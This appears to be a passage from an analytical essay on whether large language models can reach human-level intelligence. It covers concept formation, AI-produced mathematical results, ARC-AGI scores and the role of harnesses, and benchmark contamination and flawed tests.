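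Abduction may not even be the right name for what Einstein did. *Charles Sanders Peirce and the Abduction of Einstein* (2016) notes that Peirce, the philosopher who introduced the term, mostly had in mind explanations that stay close to observation. One of his favourite examples was Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses. Mechanics and doctors also use this everyday kind of abduction when they work out what is causing a noise or a rash, and LLMs can often do that.

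Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested one part of the jump that they could define exactly, which is giving up an obvious answer that the constraints rule out. In a simple version, a structure has a hidden part, and the most natural way to fill it in is with a single element. The constraints then say that:

- one element is special, and a certain reshuffle leaves it where it is
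- doing the reshuffle twice restores the original order
- the reshuffle changes something
- there are at most three elements

The only solution has three elements, with the reshuffle swapping the two that aren't special.

Fourteen models gave the ruled-out answer only once in a total of 13,300 attempts. Three commercial models gave the obvious answer in 106 of 108 trials without the constraints and the correct new one in 159 of 162 trials with them. This is good evidence against the idea that LLMs always fall back on the most familiar pattern. But the models received the constraints and the form of the answer. Shi and colleagues did not test whether models could come up with these themselves, as Einstein had to.

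### Applying a concept to something unfamiliar

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that people understand things through concepts, which they carry over to new situations by analogy. Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* describes a test that she and Martha Lewis gave to OpenAI's GPT models. If abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become? People and LLMs both answer ijkm. Mitchell and Lewis then changed the alphabet, for example by swapping b and u. The letter after t is now b, so qrst should become qrsb. People still did well, but all the GPT models did worse than before.

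The models in that test date from 2024 or earlier, and the result has another possible explanation. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the puzzle also requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which those models were bad at. When GPT-4 could write and run code to do the counting, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people. The original result is stronger evidence against the claim that language models can match human intelligence using text alone than against the claim that they can do so using tools.

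Mitchell and others returned to the question in 2025 by asking newer reasoning models to explain their answers to visual puzzles. When the puzzles came as text, the best models matched people's accuracy. But the rules they stated relied on superficial features, such as the numbers that stood for colours, more often than people's rules did. A model that relies on such features may fail when they change. Mitchell doubts that LLMs will reach humanlike understanding, because they start with language and have to extract concepts from it, whereas babies form concepts first. She doesn't deny that other machines could.

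Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, blame training practice instead. They think LLMs reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where people have already worked out rigorous abstractions. Companies have mostly assumed that larger models will pick up abstractions in other fields as a by-product. Belova and colleagues propose teaching abstractions directly, with examples generated from formal logic and from databases of how concepts relate. This might well make models better at using concepts. But the databases contain concepts that people already have, so this training wouldn't obviously teach a model to form new ones.

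### Mathematical and scientific discoveries

AI systems have produced new mathematics, though companies' announcements aren't always a good guide to how much. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The executive deleted the post after Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that the model had found the solutions in existing papers that he hadn't known about.

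A claim from January 2026 held up much better. GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for Erdős problem 728, and the proof-checking program Lean verified it. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously, and he knew of no earlier solution. Lean can confirm that each step follows, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original question and that nobody has answered it before. Erdős's wording of problem 728 was ambiguous, so they also had to work out what he had meant.

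In February 2026 eleven mathematicians set a test called First Proof. They published ten questions from their own unpublished research and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. OpenAI first said that six of its model's solutions were probably correct, then withdrew that claim for one of them after outside mathematicians examined it. Five correct proofs would still be impressive, but the retraction is a good reason to wait for independent checking.

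In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses LLMs to propose and improve programs, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, from 1969, needed 49. The result is easy for anyone to check. Zahavy says AlphaEvolve is powerful but works within a fixed framework and has a score to improve, while Einstein had no such score.

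Science outside mathematics takes longer to verify. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes Zahavy's limit as still under debate, because laboratories have confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses that Google's Co-Scientist generated. It matters that people chose which predictions to test. In the best-known case, from 2025, Co-Scientist proposed how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues in London had already reached the same answer but hadn't yet published it. Co-Scientist had access to one of their earlier papers, which contained an important part of the answer.

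Problem 728 and the matrix method refute the claim that LLMs can only repeat what people have written. They are weaker evidence against Zahavy's argument, because people chose the questions and already had the concepts needed to state them. His proposal is also mainly about the physical sciences, and he leaves open what would replace physical simulation in mathematics. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) addresses that question and argues that no one of induction, deduction and abduction can explain on its own where new mathematical content comes from.

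Forming a new concept can be part of solving a problem. Évariste Galois, for example, developed the idea of a group to find out which equations can be solved by a formula. If an AI system solved a hard problem by introducing an idea that mathematicians then used elsewhere, that would be strong evidence against Zahavy's claim, even if a person had set the problem.

If an LLM can't make this jump, how much that matters depends on the definition of human level, since the LLM could still meet Amodei's standard but not Hassabis's. Hassabis's Einstein Test, with its 1911 cutoff, is the most direct check of whether a system can make the jump, but a failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so the system might fail just because LLMs need so many examples.

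## What test scores show, and which part of the system earns them

Companies usually announce a new LLM with a table of test scores, and many readers take the rising scores as evidence that LLMs are on their way to human-level intelligence. This inference holds only if the tests measure general ability, not just skill at one kind of question, and if the scores come from the language model itself rather than from the software and tools around it.

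### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that great skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because engineers can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice, as DeepMind did with 29 million games of Go. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights in his full formula, it is

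I = average over tasks of G/(P + E),

where G is how far the task goes beyond what the system has prepared for, P is the relevant knowledge it started with, and E is its experience of the task. If two people start with the same knowledge and become equally good at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000, the first counts as more intelligent. Chollet expressed G, P and E through the lengths of the shortest programs that would do certain jobs, and no general method can calculate those lengths. In practice, anyone who wants a number needs a test that keeps P and E small and roughly equal for everybody.

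Chollet's test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. For example, the first grids might contain outlined shapes, some closed and some with a gap, and the second grids might show the closed ones filled with yellow. The test-taker then gets a new first grid with unfamiliar shapes and has to produce the second, getting every square right. Each task has a different rule, so the test-taker has to work it out from that task's few examples. He meant the tasks to require only knowledge that small children have, such as counting and the idea that objects hold together.

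People find the tasks fairly easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the contest built around the test, two people scored 97% and 98% on the original hidden tasks. For the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, two to ten untrained members of the public tried each task, and at least two solved it. So ordinary people can solve each task, though any one person might not solve them all.

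ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a human baseline, so a program that wins by trying everything gets little credit. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

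### How quickly the scores rose

Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 had scored 3.0% on the second version of the ARC-AGI test. That December, ARC Prize (2025), the foundation behind the tests, listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model, with 37.6%. In July 2026 it reported a score of 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 began even lower, with the best model at its launch getting 0.50%. Two months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own way of managing the context, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

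The most recent results come from the foundation's 2026 contest, where programs must run offline and with limited computing. The best entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% in 2025. In December 2026 the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% with open-source AI, and four teams passed the 85% target that nobody had met before. These figures come from the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

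In its runs with OpenAI's context management, Astra also took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The baseline was the median for people who completed the level. If experience, the E in Chollet's formula, is measured by the number of actions, Astra learned these games more efficiently than people did.

P, the preparation each player brings to the games, is much harder to compare. A person has a lifetime of handling objects, while Astra has its training data, which may have included many puzzles. Using games that require only a child's knowledge limits how much this preparation can help, but doesn't make it equal for both. Astra's result is therefore good evidence that it learns quickly within a new game, but weaker evidence that it is efficient as Chollet defined the term.

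### The same model with two harnesses

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes entirely from the harness, since the network was the same. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private chain of thought between actions and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six reasoning settings.

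| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the hidden games. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the text passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When Sol kept its reasoning and used compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI says its models train with these settings and its products use them.

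TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the last row of the table, where Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The gap is striking, but the title overstates the adapter's role. The adapter contains no facts about the games and doesn't choose any moves. It preserves what the model has already worked out, so it can't help unless the model makes progress itself.

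There is also no single correct way to divide the credit between the model and the harness, because the split depends on which is changed first. TNW warns that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. Of the 92.1-point difference, replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness adds 54.9 points, and then changing the harness adds 37.2. If the harness changed first, and Sol's score on the hidden games rose in the same proportion as on the public ones, Sol would go from 7.8% to about 22%, a gain of about 15 points. Replacing Sol with Astra would then add the remaining 77. The harness therefore accounts for 40% of the difference if it is changed second, but only about 16% if it is changed first.

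### Which harnesses belong to the LLM route

The tools reading of the route claim includes a harness, so the 99.9% can count in its favour. But a harness can also contain the answers. Chollet's rule for his own test seems to suit the route claim too. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he excludes harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use, if the company states the settings and the cost.

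ARC Prize's launch paper for ARC-AGI-3 describes a harness that a team at Duke University built around a few of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness's designers had supplied something the model lacked, and it only worked for the kind of game they had in mind.

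General-purpose tools don't guarantee success either. In May 2026 ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general agent harness with memory and code execution, to play the public games. It scored 5.2%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Three months later the software developer Bedi (2026) reported in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that an agent using GPT-5.6 had won all 183 public levels. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 using manuals written by GPT-5.6. Since a language model wrote the manuals, this still counts in favour of LLMs as a group, but it's hardly evidence that Gemini 3.7 Flash learns new games efficiently, because it didn't discover what was in the manuals itself.

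The adapter seems fairer than the Standard harness for comparing models with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which Astra didn't fully do. But a person whose memory failed after every move would also do badly, and nobody would conclude that her reasoning was poor.

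### Marcus and the case for hybrids

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need to work together with rule-based symbolic programs. In July 2025 he wrote an essay called *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. His argument is roughly this:

1. Neural networks apply rules unreliably, especially to cases unlike their training data.
2. Ordinary programs apply rules exactly, to any case.
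3. LLM systems improved a great deal when companies added code interpreters and other ordinary programs.
4. So the improvement is evidence for hybrid systems and not for larger neural networks.

Premise 3 is well supported. That month xAI reported that Grok 4 had answered 25.4% of a very hard set of expert questions without tools and 38.6% with them. Marcus makes a similar point about search, the systematic exploration of possible steps. AlphaGo, for example, combined neural networks with a search program that engineers wrote by hand.

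Case and Danger give more recent evidence for hybrids in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their purely symbolic program solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for a tiny fraction of a cent each. When they combined it with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest with 24%, the pair scored 31.53% on the 2026 contest's leaderboard. The size of the gain is approximate because the 24% and 31.53% scores come from different years' contests.

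Marcus's conclusion is a strong objection to the text-only reading, but the tools reading already includes code interpreters. To refute the tools reading too, he would need to show that an LLM with ordinary tools will still fall short, and that engineers must build symbolic machinery into the system's design. He believes this, since he wants systems to keep and update explicit models of the world, but the fact that calculators help is not enough evidence for it.

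### Chollet on reasoning models

Chollet used to be one of the best-known critics of LLMs, but he changed his assessment after seeing results on ARC, the test he created. Four years of scaling had raised scores on its first version only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models couldn't.

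He suggested that o3 made the jump by searching through possible chains of thought for one that solves the task, using a neural network to guide the search. On this view, each chain is a sort of program written in ordinary language, and calling the whole system an LLM is misleading. His foundation still thought in late 2025 that reasoning systems were as big an advance as the transformer, according to a summary of its analysis, *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025).

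OpenAI hasn't published o3's design, so Chollet's explanation was a guess. DeepSeek's R1 gives some reason to doubt that a separate search program is necessary. Its weights are public, and it is an ordinary transformer that writes one token after another. DeepSeek tried adding a tree search like AlphaGo's but reported that it didn't work well. Chollet could still be right that scaling next-token training was not enough and that reasoning models needed a new idea. That would count against the text-only reading but not the tools reading.

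### Tool use as something the model learns

Defenders of LLMs reply to Marcus that knowing when and how to use a tool is itself a skill, and that the network learns it. Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta showed one way to teach it in 2023. Their Toolformer model inserted requests to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text. The team kept a request if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ,

where L⁺ is the model's penalty on the following tokens when it sees the request and the tool's answer, L⁻ is the lower of its penalties without the request and with the request but no answer, and τ is a threshold. In other words, they kept a request only when the tool's answer helped the model predict what came next. Training on the surviving examples taught the model to make such requests unprompted. It solved about 40% of one set of arithmetic word problems, compared with 15% when the team switched the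 tools off. The calculator did the arithmetic, but the model had to recognize what to calculate. Companies now teach tool use mainly through reinforcement learning.

In another of ARC Prize's tests, Astra could run code while it played. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to navigate, then one for fighting and one to predict the guards' patrols, and it checked their predictions against what happened. These programs are symbolic, so Marcus can fairly call the result a hybrid, but no engineer wrote them. If the network produces the symbolic part itself whenever it needs one, the success of hybrids is no longer evidence against LLMs as a route to human-level intelligence. ARC Prize notes that its human players had no code interpreter, so this test doesn't compare Astra with people on equal terms.

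Other systems fall in between. Poetiq built a harness that has a model write code for each ARC task, then runs the code, checks it and has the model fix any errors. In December 2025, the harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. When someone objected that the method was specific to ARC, Poetiq replied that the solver was specialized but the system behind it was meant for general use, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. By July 2026, models without such a harness scored above 90%.

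When ARC Prize (2026) announced the first milestone prizes for ARC-AGI-3, it noted that one winning team had its best run with all of the team's extra machinery turned off. Models seem to need less help from specialized harnesses as they improve, which we would expect if a growing share of the skill is in the network.

### Leaked answers and broken tests

Even if the network is responsible for the score, the test may not measure what people think it does. SWE-bench is a set of 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects. A model gets the code and a description of the problem, and its solution must pass the project's own tests. Companies mostly reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked, and the best scores were about 80%.

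In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting those scores. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected working solutions. A test might look for a function name that the description never mentions. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some official solutions from memory, presumably because the projects are public and were in the training data.

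Tests that reject working solutions make models look worse than they are. About 82 of the 500 problems (16%) have this flaw, so a programmer whose every solution worked might score only 84%. Memorized solutions make models look better than they are, and can even pass a test that a working solution written from scratch would fail. The audit therefore shows that a score of 80% is hard to interpret, but not that the models' real ability was lower.

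Landgrebe and Smith use the audit in a wider argument about contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data. A little algebra shows the difficulty. If a model has memorized a fraction c of the answers and gets a fraction a of the rest right, its score is

S = c + (1 − c)a.

A model could score 70% by getting 70% of the questions right without any leaked answers, or by memorizing 40% of the answers and getting half of the other questions right. Outsiders usually don't know what share of the answers a model has memorized. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect this contamination. In a 2024 test, Chunyuan Deng and colleagues hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions and asked models to supply it. GPT-4 gave the exact missing words 57% of the time on one popular exam, which is hard to explain unless it had seen the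 questions.

Landgrebe and Smith also criticize Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. If a company enters 27 equally good versions and each rating has a random error of about 10 points, the highest rating will typically be about 20 points too high. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

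Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it came out in 2025, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro includes code that isn't public, but its tasks are also longer and harder, so contamination (test material appearing in the training data) explains only part of the difference.

They also acknowledge that this does little to support their own thesis. "It would of course be a mistake," they write, "to conclude that the benchmark evidence vindicates" it. A flawed test can't show whether an ability is present or absent, and they accept that models keep improving, though more modestly, on tests that resist contamination.

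### Contamination and the ARC scores

Leaked answers are much less likely to explain the ARC results. The contest's final test uses tasks that the organizers have never published, and the programs run offline, so Chen's system can't have looked up the answers when it scored 91.25%.

Familiarity with the type of task is harder to exclude. ARC's files represent each colour by a digit. ARC Prize found that a model's reasoning referred to the right colours although nobody had told it which colour each digit stood for, so its training must have included ARC data. Practising on the public tasks is legitimate, and people also do better on a second puzzle of the same kind. But this practice gives the model more prior knowledge of ARC than a newcomer has, so a high score may reflect a skill at coloured grids that doesn't carry over to other tasks.

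In 2025, Dhar and colleagues compared models' ARC scores with their user ratings and their results on practical tasks. They found that a model that did better on ARC wasn't necessarily better on the other measures. User ratings have the defects that Landgrebe and Smith describe, so when they disagree with ARC scores, we can't tell which is wrong. In December 2026, Zvi wrote in *AI #197* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was intelligent but had become worse at many kinds of useful work. This is one experienced user's impression, but it is consistent with what Dhar and colleagues found.

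ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. Unlike most of life, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and none lasts for months or requires dealing with difficult colleagues. As with exams and contests, success at these games is weaker evidence that an LLM could learn a job than that a person could, because LLMs' strengths are much more uneven than people's.

### How earlier predictions turned out

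Critics of LLMs have often named specific things the models would never do, which models later did. In January 2022 LeCun said that even a far larger GPT would not learn that a phone on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people even when it solved a game, but Astra needed about half as many as people did.

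Some critics have done better with general forecasts. In March 2024 Marcus predicted that the year would bring several models at the level of GPT-4, but no massive advance and no reliable way to stop models from making things up. He was mostly right, though o3's result on ARC in late December was a bigger advance than he had expected. ARC Prize (2024) presented its contest as a test of whether AGI needs new ideas. If training models to reason counts as a new idea, Chollet was right to doubt plain scaling, but the idea arrived much sooner than most critics expected, and it worked on LLMs.

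Supporters have more often been wrong about how soon machines would replace people at work. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years or perhaps ten, but radiologists are still in demand. In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he said this was true of much of Anthropic, but it wasn't true of programming in general.

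By contrast, forecasters have tended to underestimate test scores. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best result on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. They expected 12.7%, and Google's Minerva model reached 50.3%. These are only well-known examples, and people remember the most spectacular failures. Still, they suggest that progress tends to come sooner than people expect on tests and later in jobs, which would make sense if the tests leave out much of what the jobs require.

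Some predictions are still open. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested when the company released Astra in September 2026 that people would look back and say AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model. He set no standard that could prove him wrong. Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail tests that keep introducing unfamiliar material, and ARC-AGI-3 comes close to being such a test. The results so far count against their prediction, though Landgrebe and Smith could answer that games with fixed rules are not the open environments they have in mind.

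Marcus has made the most precise commitment. In December 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a Pulitzer-quality book, making a Nobel-quality discovery and producing more than 10,000 lines of nearly bug-free code for a customer who isn't an expert. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if Marcus wins.
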